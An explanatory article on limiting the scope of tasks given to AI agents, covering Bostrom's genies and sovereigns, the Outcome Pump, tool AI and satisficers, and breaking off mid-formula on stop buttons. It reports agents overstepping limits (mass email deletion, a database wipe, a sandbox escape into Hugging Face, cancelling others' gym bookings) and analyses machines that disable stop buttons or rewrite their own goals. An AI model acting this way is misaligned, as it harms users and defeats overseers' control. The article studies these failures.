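# Limiting the scope of tasks given to autonomous AI systems

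## What it means to limit an assignment

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running programs, sending messages or editing files. Its principal is the person or organization it acts for. Most agents can do far more than any single job requires, so the principal needs a way to keep the agent to the job it was given. In the 2010s, AI-safety theorists studied this problem for hypothetical machines far more capable than people, and asked how to give such a machine a goal it could finish. More recently, security engineers and computer scientists have encountered the problem in agents that people already use, which sometimes delete, send or publish things that nobody asked them to.

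*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) opens with a fictional user, Emily, who asks an agent, roughly, to tidy her inbox and suggest what to delete. She gets her list of recommendations, then notices that the agent has already archived several threads and deleted a handful of emails. The deleted emails were promotions and she lost nothing important, but the agent did something she had not asked for.

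Emily's request fits in one sentence, but its scope has several parts. Scope is the set of outcomes, means, resources and time that an assignment covers. Emily wants a list, not an emptier mailbox. The agent should work in her work inbox, not the team's shared folders, and only today, so next month's mail is outside the job. She presumably expects it to use a few minutes of computing time and spend no money. It may read and sort messages, but it probably may not forward them to an outside service for classification. Some side effects would not bother her, such as messages now showing as read, but others might, such as a cancelled newsletter. The scope also includes when the agent should stop and when it should ask before then, such as when it reaches a thread with a lawyer.

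Emily stated the outcome and almost nothing else, which is normal. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a study of programming agents on harmless tasks, starts from the observation that users rarely list which actions are off-limits, so the agent has to infer the scope from context.

It is possible to write more of it down. Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe an assignment as a list of seven items,

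$$C = (I, O, S, R, T, \Phi, \Psi),$$

where $I$ is the input the agent receives, $O$ the form and minimum quality of the output, $S$ the set of skills and tools it may use, $R$ a budget for each resource, $T$ a start time and a maximum duration, $\Phi$ the criteria of success and $\Psi$ the conditions that end the job whether or not it succeeded. Each success criterion $\phi_i$ carries a weight $w_i$, and the agent has fulfilled the contract once the weights of the criteria it meets add up to a threshold $\theta$. Exceeding any single budget ends the contract, however little the agent has used of the others. Their motivating case is a group of four research agents, two of which fell into a loop of asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days and produced a bill of $47,000, because the system had no budget and no stop condition.

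This list has no separate item for two parts of Emily's scope: the side effects she would accept and when the agent should pause and ask. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) offers a fuller scheme with eleven dimensions, including value limits, the right to delegate, required human approvals and an expiry date. Someone would still have to fill in the entries, which is a lot of work to expect from a person who wants her inbox tidied.

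### Capability and authority

An agent's capability is what it can technically do with its model, tools and credentials, while its authority is what the principal has permitted it to do. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, notes that an agent may have the technical means to send emails, make payments or wipe a database, but lack permission to use them for the goal at hand. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls the grant of authority a mandate and stresses that the principal can revoke it. Revoking a mandate is different from switching the agent off, and different parties can hold the two powers. For example, when a vendor runs an agent for a customer, the vendor can be the one able to switch it off while the customer holds the mandate.

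The distinction between capability and authority hardly mattered with older machines. A thermostat can turn a heater on and off, and whoever installed it wants it to do both. A payroll program calculates wages and issues payments on a schedule. It may pay someone twice by mistake, but it will not cancel a supplier's contract to free up cash for wages, because its code has no instructions for doing so. By specifying what the program does, its programmers determined both what it could do and, approximately, what it was allowed to do. Ordinary software still needs access controls, since the wrong person may run it, but its owner can know beforehand what it will try to do.

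Foster distinguishes AI agents from conventional automation by where their behavior comes from. Conventional automation executes a policy, a mapping from situations to responses that a developer fixed before deployment. An agent built on a large language model generates its course of action while it runs, based on its goal, observations, memory and available tools. Foster treats this as a continuum from fixed procedures, through adjustable procedures and planning programs, to open-ended generation. Advance inspection is much less effective at the open-ended end because the plan does not exist until somebody enters a goal. Engineers can examine a fixed policy before releasing it, but they cannot list all of an agent's behaviors beforehand and remove the unwanted ones.

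An agent's tools can let it do much more than its assignment requires. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a survey of 177,000 tools that developers have published for agents, distinguishes narrow tools, such as one that searches for concert tickets, from general-purpose ones, such as those that control a web browser or run arbitrary code. A narrow tool can still do damage (one in the survey sends cryptocurrency), but it only slightly expands what an agent can do. A browser lets the agent act on every website where the user has an account, so an agent assigned to tidy an inbox through a browser can also shop, post and bank.

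Users now tend to grant authority in vaguer terms than they used to. Clicking a button marked "delete" clearly permits one operation and leaves a record of that permission. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) points out that an agent works from free-form language and has to infer from it both the plan and the extent of its own authority. Giving the agent a job title doesn't define that authority either. In Shajari's example, a language model in the role of research analyst may be able to construct a valid order to a stockbroker. The role steers the model's behavior, but it neither grants permission to trade nor physically prevents a trade. Permission can also be conditional. For example, an agent with authority to place orders of up to $10,000 may still have to hold an $8,000 order until a compliance officer clears it.

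### Goals that end, and the genie

A bounded goal is one that a system can fully meet with limited effort, in a limited region and time. An open-ended goal can always be met a little better with more effort, so it is never complete. The standard example, which *Task goal* repeats, is "make as many paperclips as possible", since that covers every paperclip anywhere, now and in future. "List the messages in this inbox that I could delete" is bounded, whereas "keep my inbox as clean as possible" is open-ended and would reward an agent for unsubscribing, filtering and eventually discouraging people from writing. Wording alone does not guarantee that a goal is bounded, as the old story of the enchanted broom that keeps filling a cauldron suggests.

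In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far exceed human intelligence, the philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies AI systems partly by this difference. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world to pursue broad and possibly very long-range objectives. A sovereign need not be powerful. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, notes that an AI holding down an office job on its own initiative would count as one. In the inbox example, an oracle says which messages are safe to delete, a genie deletes the ones its user picks and then stops, and a sovereign manages her correspondence from then on.

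Bostrom saw little difference between a genie and a sovereign. A good genie would follow the intention behind a command instead of its literal wording, and a machine that understands intentions that well could often predict the next command, which would make waiting for it seem like a formality. In his chapter *Oracles, genies, sovereigns, tools*, he also argues that a stop command works only when the failure is benign. If carrying out the existing order has become the genie's final goal, it will ignore an order to stop. He concluded that the types differ more in the precautions they allow than in what they could ultimately achieve, since each can imitate the others. People can confine an oracle to a sealed computer. A genie is harder to confine, though its designers may be able to limit its ambitions. Neither precaution is available for a sovereign.

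The AI-safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky took the genie as the more promising thing to build. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* sets out his case (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system with broad abilities at or above the human level). A task-directed AGI follows a series of orders from people, each of which it can complete with a bounded amount of effort and resources. Yudkowsky gives four reasons why making such a system safe might be easier than making a sovereign safe, and each comes with a condition:

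- The system can question its user before and during the task. This helps only if it recognizes that something is ambiguous.
- It can be weaker. A sovereign would presumably improve itself without limit, whereas a task needs only enough power to get that task done, provided that designers can solve the problems of holding a system at that level.
- The task ends. It takes up a limited region of space and time and then it is over, so long as the system does not rate the result higher and higher as it puts in more effort.
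- Its designers have to specify less of human value. Describing "cure cancer" so that no patient dies of the cure is hard, but it may be easier than describing everything that people care about.

He wrote that the step down from sovereign to task might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". He also warned of moral hazard, because whoever gives the orders holds great power for as long as the system runs and is constantly tempted to misuse it.

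Paul Christiano, another AI-safety researcher, disputed the case in the comments. He imagined a copy of the genie that consults a person only occasionally and otherwise predicts what the person would have said. He argued that the copy is about as safe as the original if its predictions are good, and that most wrong predictions would lead to harmless mistakes. The original, he added, needs a human for every medium-term or long-term decision, which soon becomes impractical. Yudkowsky answered that a cautious machine might make someone a burrito without being able to predict what humanity would think about the long-run effects of machine-made burritos, and that the first ability is probably much easier to build. Christiano doubted that a system could carry out instructions without predicting its user about equally well.

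Neither of them had experimental evidence, and the question was about machines that did not exist. But Christiano's doubt applies to the inbox case too. To work out that "suggest" excludes "delete", the agent already has to predict what Emily would say if asked. When a task is limited, its designers don't have to specify all of human value, but the agent still has to understand a good deal about the person who assigned it.

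### Scope is separate from competence and from harm

An out-of-scope action is an action the principal did not authorize, whether or not it causes harm. The clearest demonstration that this depends on the permission, and on nothing in the action itself, comes from the design of *ScopeBench* (2026), a test for agents. Each of its tasks comes either with a statement of scope, casual or formal, or with none. The agent can produce what the task asks for only by doing things that the statement forbids; where there is no statement, the very same actions are allowed. If $y(a_k, \tau, \sigma)$ equals 1 when action $a_k$ in the run $\tau$ violates the scope statement $\sigma$, and 0 otherwise, the verdict on the whole run is

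$$Y(\tau, \sigma) = \max_k \, y(a_k, \tau, \sigma),$$

so one violation among a hundred proper steps is enough. A run that succeeds under a scope statement is thereby a proven violation, while a run that fails tells the examiner nothing about whether the agent kept to its limits.

Ordinary tests of ability would count a task as a success even if the agent exceeded its scope while completing it. Zhang and colleagues give every task a list of completion criteria and a list of out-of-scope actions, and judge each run against both. In one case, the principal asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult a forum. The agent reports the correct fix but publishes sensitive code in a forum reply along the way. Agents took out-of-scope actions in nearly one in five completed runs. An agent can also fail at a task while staying within its scope, for example by returning a useless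 list of emails and changing nothing.

An agent can cause harm without overstepping, for example if it deletes a folder on explicit instructions and the folder turns out to matter. Emily's case is overstepping without harm, and a real case from February 2026 involved both. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, told an agent called OpenClaw to suggest what to archive or delete and, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent had worked well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but on her main inbox it deleted more than 200 messages, and she had to run to the computer to stop it.

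The breach is the same as in Emily's case, and the damage differed because the agent happened to pick different messages. Zhang and colleagues argue that the harmless breach still matters, because it weakens the user's control and because a professional may have to answer for what her agent did. A user who would have approved the deletions anyway has arguably lost very little on a single occasion, but she learned of them only afterwards, and she cannot infer from the harmless outcome which messages the agent will delete next time.

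A technical weakness can cause a breach of scope, even though the two are distinct problems. Yue said in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that the bigger inbox filled the model's context window, the text it can take into account at once, and triggered a step that compresses earlier material to make room. Her instruction to wait was apparently lost in the compression. Weeks of good work on the small inbox had given her no warning that this could happen.

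### Where a limit can go

A designer or a principal can limit an assignment at five points, all of which apply to the inbox job. The goal can be one that a single finished list satisfies, perhaps with a penalty for every change to the mailbox that the list did not require. The search for plans can be shallow, so that the system settles for an ordinary way of sorting mail instead of looking for the most extreme one. The instructions can explicitly forbid deletion, as Yue's did. The access can be read-only, so that an attempt to delete fails even if the model has misunderstood or forgotten its instructions. Finally, a person or a program can check each action before it takes effect. Read-only access would have prevented the deletion of Yue's messages, but it would not have kept an agent from reading messages it had no need to open.

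## The comparison with a powerful tool that nobody fully understands

People who argue for narrow assignments often compare an advanced AI system to a magic servant, or to a powerful device whose owner does not know how it works. One such servant is the enchanted broom in Goethe's 1797 poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice". In the retelling by *Cultivating Intelligence*, an Urbanomic essay on AI ethics, a young sorcerer casts a spell on a broom to make it do his chores, then panics when the house starts to flood. He has forgotten the word that stops the broom, and when he splits it with an axe, both halves keep fetching water.

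### Wiener's machines that people cannot stop in time

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), applied the poem to computers in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He argued against the common belief that a machine can only do what its makers put into it, so people can always step in and change its course. His counterexample was a checkers program that learned from the record of past games and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, was clearly better than the man who had programmed it. The programmer had chosen which features of a position it would consider, but the program adjusted the weight of each one, and its tactics could surprise him. Wiener allowed that people might eventually be able to understand any machine, but this is little use if they understand it only after the machine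 has finished.

To stop a machine in time, a person needs information as well as a switch. Wiener illustrated this with a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand up because he gets no signal about where his limbs are. He also described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt with a huge stock of unsellable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Nothing in this example happens especially fast, and the owner could have closed the factory at any time in those six months if he had known.

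Wiener also warned about badly stated purposes. He retold "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident. He worried about military machines for the same reason. A machine that learned strategy from war games with the wrong scoring rules could win on points even if the country was lost. If people use a machine they cannot interrupt in time, he wrote, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". In a later passage quoted by the writer Arbesman, he wrote that the user must ask the right questions in advance "without fully understanding the operations of the ...".

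Wiener's warning leaves room for a somewhat imperfect instruction if someone can see what the machine is doing and stop it in time. That is one reason to prefer short tasks with visible intermediate results.

### The Outcome Pump

Yudkowsky, who later made the case for building genies instead of sovereigns, had taken a much darker view of wishes in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). His imaginary Outcome Pump has no mind and no malice. It contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a specified outcome occurs. The user can also give each outcome its own reset probability, which shifts the odds without fixing the result. If outcome $i$ would ordinarily happen with probability $p_i$, and the device resets it with probability $r_i$, then the chance that it is the one that finally happens is

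$$P(i) = \frac{p_i(1-r_i)}{\sum_j p_j(1-r_j)}.$$

With a fair coin, a 99% reset probability for heads and 1% for tails, the odds become 99 to 1 in favor of tails.

In the story, the user sits in a wheelchair outside a burning building with his mother trapped inside. The pump does not accept English, so he holds up a photograph for its scanner to identify her and sets the reset probability to fall as she gets further from the center of the building. The gas main then explodes, destroying the building and quickly throwing her body away from where its center used to be.

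The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button. Any future in which the user presses it has a reset probability of nearly 1, which should steer the device away from results that upset him. As he reaches for the button, a burning beam falls on him and kills him. The safeguard penalizes only futures in which he presses the button, so it doesn't steer the device away from a future in which he dies before he can press it.

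Suppose the user had thought of explosions and given a high reset probability to any future in which the building's materials spread over too large a volume. His mother then falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky drafts a longer wish that also rules out falls, crumbling walls, and a rescue worker who carries out the body after the fire, but it is still far from complete. Each clause expresses one judgment about one path to the goal, and there are far too many paths to list. A human rescuer needs none of these clauses because she would never think of blowing up the building. The user also cares whether his mother is burned or terrified, and he would sacrifice the family dog, but not another person, to save her. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless whatever grants it shares all of the wisher's criteria for judging the result.

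The explosion is less inevitable than the story makes it seem. Suppose firefighters would bring the mother out in one future in ten, and a gas explosion would throw her out in one in a million (both numbers are invented). By the formula above, the explosion becomes the likelier result only if its chance of escaping a reset, $1-r_i$, is more than 100,000 times the rescue's. If the user gave every future with his mother outside the building the same chance, he would most likely see firefighters. Part of the danger therefore comes from how steeply the device rewards each extra meter, and a designer could limit that without describing any more of human morality.

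### A box that optimizes any function

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, described a simpler device in a talk at Google, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. He imagined a box that accepts a description of any mathematical function and returns an input that makes the function's output extremely large. The box takes no actions, but Soares said he still would not know how to use it to develop a new technology without causing a catastrophe.

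Soares did know how to use the tool to mine bitcoin or prove theorems. For a theorem, the function can be 1 if a text is a valid proof and 0 if it is not. A short program can check that, and a bizarre proof does no harm. Putting a strawberry on a plate, another of his examples, is harder to specify because the function has to score states of the physical world, and carrying out the plan also brings about all its other effects. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's explanation that when an objective depends on only $k$ of the $n$ variables in a problem, optimizing it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. In the burning building example, the objective included distance but omitted the mother's health.

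A modest version of this happened in a laboratory. Soares describes an experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary program to design a circuit that would produce an oscillating signal. The resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a radio, which picked up a signal from the testing equipment and played it back, and it left the available capacitor unused. It passed the test without being an oscillator. Although the program was simple and had few options to search, it found a solution that its designers had not pictured.

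These cases support a practical argument for limiting an AI system's tasks. If people cannot follow how a system reaches its results, they have to judge it by those results, so they should give it tasks whose results they can check and whose failures they can tolerate. Soares likewise recommended starting with goals of limited scope.

But getting the user's mother out of the burning building was a small job. It involved one person, one address and a few minutes, and he could easily check whether she was outside. A short request doesn't limit how it is carried out, and a check that covers only the stated wish misses everything the wish left out. Proofs are a favorable case because the check covers everything that matters. To check an agent's work on her inbox, Emily would have to look for missing messages as well as read the list of recommendations.

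### The genie coefficient

*AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), by computer scientist Barath Raghavan and security technologist Bruce Schneier, revives the comparison for agents that people already use. It opens with three incidents. In April, an agent doing a routine task deleted a company's database and all its backups. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of a test and stole the answers from another company. In a case reported in August, an agent got its user into a full gym class by finding a way to cancel other people's reservations.

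*Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue* (2026) gives more detail about the July incident. OpenAI was measuring how well the model could hack, so it had switched off the safety filters and put the model in an isolated environment without internet access. The model got out anyway, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took thousands of actions there over a weekend. Raghavan and Schneier point out that filtering out bad instructions would not have helped, because there was nothing wrong with the instructions. The case is weak evidence about ordinary agents, though, because the testers had asked for hacking and removed the usual safeguards. The gym booking is more typical of what a user might ask for.

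*Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026) proposes a measure named after the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. The genie coefficient is the distance between a user's request, as a reasonable person would understand it, and what the AI actually does. The paper distinguishes two kinds of failure. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted King Midas his golden touch, follows the literal request but not its intent, as when an agent asked for coffee buys a plantation. A "golem" gets the right result but harms other people in the process, for example by posing as millions of buyers to get one concert ticket. The measure excludes plain mistakes, such as fetching figures for the wrong quarter, and prompt injection, in which an outsider tricks the agent into doing something it shouldn't.

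The measurement would go roughly as follows:

1. Testers build a walled-off copy of a real system, with working tools that the agent could misuse.
2. They write tasks that each contain a tempting choice, one that satisfies the literal request but that a reasonable person would reject. Some tasks have no honest solution. Testers can also repeat a request in different contexts that call for different actions.
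3. They run the same model in several harnesses. A harness is the ordinary code around a model that decides when to call it and which tools it can reach, and the comparison shows which restrictions actually keep the agent in line.
4. Human judges decide what a reasonable person would have meant.
5. Testers score the two kinds of failure separately and together, using the agent's worst behavior and weighting each failure by the harm it would cause.
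6. They report the score alongside task completion, since an agent that refused every job or asked endless questions would otherwise look perfect.

The essays give no formula, harm weights or results, so for now the coefficient is a plan for a benchmark. Judges will disagree about what is reasonable and how much harm a cancelled gym booking does. The tests also need good containment. A commenter on Schneier and Raghavan's essay noted that a permissive environment with real temptations is much like the one OpenAI's model escaped from.

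The lists of out-of-scope actions that Zhang and colleagues wrote for each task already partly measure whether a system does what its user meant, so Schneier and Raghavan go too far when they also claim, in the essay on the July incident, that no existing benchmark scores this. EHO Musings' *The Genie Problem* (2026) objects that people have been trying to measure intent since ChatGPT appeared. It would still be useful to weight failures by harm and compare harnesses.

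### What agents understand

Current language models usually understand what an ordinary person would mean by a request, while the genie of folklore does not. If asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, a model will suggest calling the fire department. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents mostly stayed within scope. Raghavan and Schneier therefore overstate their case when they write that grasping the unstated context of a request "is not yet among its skills", since agents can do this, though not reliably.

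This does not quite refute Yudkowsky. In a note added to the Outcome Pump essay in 2024, he wrote that he had never meant that a superintelligent machine would fail to understand human values. His point was about how much a designer has to build into the machine's objective. Soares likewise distinguished a system's model of the world from its objective. A system can learn a great deal about what people mean and use that knowledge to pursue some other objective, and it may do what they mean only as long as doing so serves that objective.

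The distinction is sound, but it fits the Outcome Pump better than a language model. The pump's user had to write the objective himself, as a distance. Developers train language models to act on what users mean, and the models usually do. Experiments would have to test whether they still do so in unfamiliar situations or when an honest solution is hard to find, but the 2026 incidents suggest that they sometimes don't.

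A genie obeys the literal words of a request, but some agents fail by not following them. Summer Yue's agent, for example, deleted her messages after apparently losing her instruction to wait. The blog post *AI Isn't a Genie, It's an Intern* suggests comparing an agent to a new intern, who means well, lacks context and ought to ask. This comparison fits Emily's agent better than the genie does, but it fits the Hugging Face break-in less well, because an intern would not need to be told not to break in.

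### Karnofsky's proposal to keep AI a tool

"Tool" is also an awkward word for something that picks its own steps. Schneier and Raghavan report an example from the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Anthropic's Fable model to track down a stray scroll bar in a web app. Fable found the bug, and along the way it opened browsers, wrote its own screenshot program, built a page to reproduce the bug and set up a local web server to collect measurements, none of which Willison had asked for.

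In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed AI systems that recommend actions without carrying them out. He criticized the institute, which later became MIRI, for ignoring the difference between tools and agents. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the user to follow it, change it or ignore it. In his scheme, tools and agents both first calculate which action $A$ would maximize a parameter $P$, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out $A$, while a tool summarizes the calculation for its user, including the likely effects of $A$ and the main alternatives.

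Karnofsky argued that programmers can leave out the execution wherever they can separate the two steps. He expected advanced AI to allow this because nearly all existing software did. He also saw no reason for a tool to deceive anyone, since neither of its steps is an instruction to bring about a high value of $P$. If it needed more data, it could recommend collecting some, and people could let it collect data on its own once that had proved safe.

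Stuart Armstrong, an AI-safety researcher, replied in *Tools versus agents* (2012) that nearly the whole problem lies in how the tool summarizes its plans. A powerful plan would read like "fund that research lab, send this email to this politician", and people would depend on the tool's summary to learn the outcome. If a good summary is one that people will later agree with, then a plan could rewire their minds to agree with its summary, and that summary would count as good. He added that a plan people would abandon halfway is a poor way to reach a goal, so a search for effective plans favors those that nobody wants to stop until it is too late. He judged a tool only slightly safer than an agent.

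The commenters under Armstrong's post identified what the dispute turns on, which is what the system is searching over. The two possibilities are

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \mathbb{E}[P \mid a \text{ is carried out}] \quad\text{and}\quad m^* = \arg\max_m \mathbb{E}[P \mid m \text{ is shown}].$$

Karnofsky's tool computes $a^*$ and passes it to a fixed display routine, so nothing selects the wording for its effect on the reader. A system that computes $m^*$ chooses its messages by what they will cause people to do, so it is an agent that acts by talking. Armstrong's fear of a seductive summary applies mainly to this second system. His point about abandoned plans can also apply to Karnofsky's tool, if its prediction accounts for whether people would finish carrying out the plan.

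Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) examined Karnofsky's sketch of a short program that works out what the user wants, predicts the outcome of every possible action and reports the best one. Yudkowsky said the sketch did not show how the program would understand the user, model the world, find a good plan without trying them all, or explain that plan. An agent also needs the first three abilities, so he thought most of the safety work would remain.

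Explaining a recommendation is also harder than it sounds. If a chess computer recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a planning system recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that will cure cancer, he wrote, people may be unable to verify how the protein will fold. (A laboratory can at least test the protein before any patient takes it, which isn't possible with a plan for reorganizing an economy.) In his view, nobody had turned the English phrase "just make suggestions" into a safe algorithm. He also disputed that software normally waits for approval before acting, since cars apply stability control and trading programs place orders without it.

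Karnofsky responded in the comments on that reply by proposing a procedure. The program would compute a policy, print it in readable form, answer questions about its effects and contain no code for carrying it out. People would inspect the policy, adjust the program until the result looked safe, and then carry out the policy by other means. They would automate more only after many good results. He applied this to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI combines the predictions of a vast number of programs, each of which may represent the world differently, so its users would have no idea which parts of the calculation were about people or buildings.

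Much of what Karnofsky said holds for current agents. A language model produces text, including proposed commands, and the harness runs the commands. Programmers can separate the two steps, because a harness can display a command as easily as execute it. Developers have often chosen execution, partly because waiting for people is slow. Armstrong's worry about summaries also applies, in a less dramatic form, when a user has to approve a long command that she cannot read.

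Wiener's operator who finds out too late is the part of the comparison that has held up best, while the literal-minded servant has held up worst. Yue's agent and OpenAI's model both got a long way before anyone stopped them, and a better grasp of language would not have given their operators more time. The Outcome Pump remains a good argument against relying on a list of forbidden results, though such a list is more useful to an agent that understands its purpose. The case for small, checkable jobs depends on people being unable to follow an agent's steps as it takes them, not on the genie. This problem grows as agents get faster and work for longer, however well they understand English.

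## Writing a goal that can be finished

Suppose a designer can write a machine's goal from scratch and wants it to do one small job. The standard exercise is the enchanted broom again, this time in Disney's version, where Mickey Mouse orders it to fill a cauldron. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* adds a deadline of 1 pm and gives the broom a score function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome $o$:

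$$U(o) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the cauldron is at least 90\% full by 1 pm} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

This goal looks bounded. It covers only one cauldron, nothing after 1 pm counts, and the maximum score is 1. The broom doesn't earn a point for each bucket, so it has no obvious reason to overfill the cauldron.

### Why the broom keeps pouring

Whether the job ever ends also depends on how the broom chooses what to do. Assume that it is an expected-utility maximizer, a system that picks the plan with the highest average score, weighted by its own probabilities. For a plan $\pi$, that average is

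$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] = 1 \cdot P(\text{full} \mid \pi) + 0 \cdot P(\text{not full} \mid \pi) = P(\text{full} \mid \pi).$$

So the broom is maximizing the probability that the cauldron is full, as far as it can tell. That probability never reaches 1, because the broom's camera may be faulty, its memory may be corrupt, or the cauldron may have a slow leak. Cromwell's rule, a principle in statistics, is to avoid giving any factual claim a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because no later evidence could then change that probability.

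Suppose the broom has filled the cauldron and assigns a 99.9% probability to it being full, and another bucket would raise this to 99.99%. Fetching the bucket adds $0.9999 - 0.999 = 0.0009$ to the broom's expected score and subtracts nothing, because the score has no term for water, effort or wet floors. Stopping adds nothing, so the broom fetches the bucket.

The same comparison then comes up again, and the result is a series of plans

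$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_1] < \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_2] < \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_3] < \cdots$$

in which each plan takes more work than the one before. The broom might fill the cauldron past the brim in case that is what "full" means, then install a second camera, then station another broom to watch for leaks. If every step removed nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, the gains would be 0.0009, 0.00009, 0.000009 and so on. A maximizer has no minimum below which it ignores a gain. The deadline only cuts the series off at the most the broom can do before 1 pm, which for a powerful machine could be a great deal.

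Soares used the same broom in his MIRI talk and also blamed what Mickey had left out. Mickey's own scores would include something like −10 for a flooded workshop, −1,000,000 for a death and +0.2 for a funny result. With the flood included, the extra bucket would not be worth pouring if it raised the chance of a flood by more than 9 in 100,000. People probably stop pouring at a sensible point because they have many competing concerns like these. A designer trying to write them all down would have the same trouble as the user of the Outcome Pump. A small penalty per bucket would stop the extra buckets, but the broom could still spend its time on cameras and guards, which would carry no penalty.

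### Accepting a plan that is good enough

Arbital keeps the same score but changes the decision rule. The broom becomes a satisficer, a system that accepts any plan whose expected score meets a fixed threshold, here $\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi] \geq 0.95$. Filling the cauldron once has an expected score of 0.999, so it passes. Adding another bucket would still raise the expected score, but the rule does not favor higher scores above the threshold, so the broom can carry out its plan and stop. A ceiling on the score was not enough, because some doubt always kept the maximizer's expected score slightly below the ceiling.

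This goal still allows harmful behavior. The broom could meet it by flooding the whole workshop, since that would also fill the cauldron. It could also fill the cauldron properly and then wreck the town at 2 pm, because nothing after 1 pm affects the score. The broom's subprocesses may also have open-ended goals, such as using memory as efficiently as possible. Soares warned that if designers can't keep track of such subprocesses, a safe top-level goal may make no difference.

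A satisficer accepts any plan that meets its threshold. Many plans usually do, whereas a maximizer rarely finds even two plans exactly tied for best. Which acceptable plan the satisficer carries out depends on how it searches. A simple search would probably find "carry water until the cauldron is full" long before it found a plan that causes a flood, but a more powerful or more exotic search might find the flood first. Designers can add a penalty for side effects, or use a quantilizer, which picks at random from the best fraction of a trusted set of ordinary actions.

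### Satisficers that turn into maximizers

One acceptable plan is especially awkward. In Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a satisficer that can modify itself meets its target by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Armstrong's argument starts from the inequality

$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a maximizer of } U \text{ exists}] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid \text{a satisficer of } U \text{ exists}],$$

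which holds because a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected score and a satisficer sometimes doesn't. If the satisficer would otherwise need a complicated strategy to reach its target, the rewrite may be the easier route.

A commenter gave the example of Sally the Satisficer, who is content with expected winnings of 9 paperclips. She enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10. Sally knows that she would take the 9, because 9 is enough, so her expected winnings are $\tfrac12 \cdot 8 + \tfrac12 \cdot 9 = 8.5$. As a maximizer, she would turn down the 9 and get 10, so her expected winnings would be $\tfrac12 \cdot 8 + \tfrac12 \cdot 10 = 9$. She can therefore reach her target only if she rewrites herself before the toss.

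The example assumes that Sally can rewrite herself, that the other players won't punish her for being a maximizer (an exception Armstrong allows for), that her usual behavior falls short of her target, and that she judges one move at a time. If she could choose a whole strategy at the start, she would plan to refuse the 9 paperclips, as a maximizer would, without needing to become one. Another commenter proposed putting the limit into the score itself, so that a tenth paperclip is worth nothing to her. She then gains nothing by rewriting herself, since her expected score is 8.5 either way. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximizer, only with a capped score. The broom that floods the workshop is also a maximizer with a capped score.

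He concluded that people should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers, unless their designers have ruled out every variant of this move. That seems too strong for the cauldron. The ordinary plan passes at 0.999, so the broom doesn't need to rewrite itself, although the rule doesn't forbid it. Sally needs the rewrite because her target is barely within reach, so it makes sense to set thresholds that ordinary plans clear comfortably. Even with such a threshold, as a third commenter pointed out, a satisficer may meet its target by building a helper that gathers resources without limit and may keep going after the satisficer is done.

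In *Defining a proper satisficer*, Armstrong later tried to define a better satisficer as an agent that would neither effectively help a maximizer of its score nor effectively resist a minimizer of it. A commenter objected that a satisficer would probably help the maximizer up to a point. The designs in *Aspiration based non maximizing AI agent designs* aim to make the expected value of some quantity equal to a target, so the agent should avoid overshooting as well as undershooting. If the quantity were liters of water in the workshop, this would discourage a flood. But a coin toss between no water and twice the right amount also has the correct expected value, so the designer would also have to limit the spread of outcomes.

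### Why a stop button does not settle it

If the broom won't stop by itself, Mickey might want a button that stops it. A maximizing broom has a reason to disable the button, because a broom that stops early is less likely to end up with a full cauldron. Soares first considered giving it a score of 1 for suspending itself once someone has pressed the button. The broom then has a reason to influence whether anyone presses it, depending on whether suspending itself or filling the cauldron looks easier. His next version makes both cases equally good:

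$$U_{\text{switch}} = \begin{cases} U_{\text{normal}} & \text{if the button is off} \\ U_{\text{suspend}} + \theta & \text{if the button is on,} \end{cases}$$

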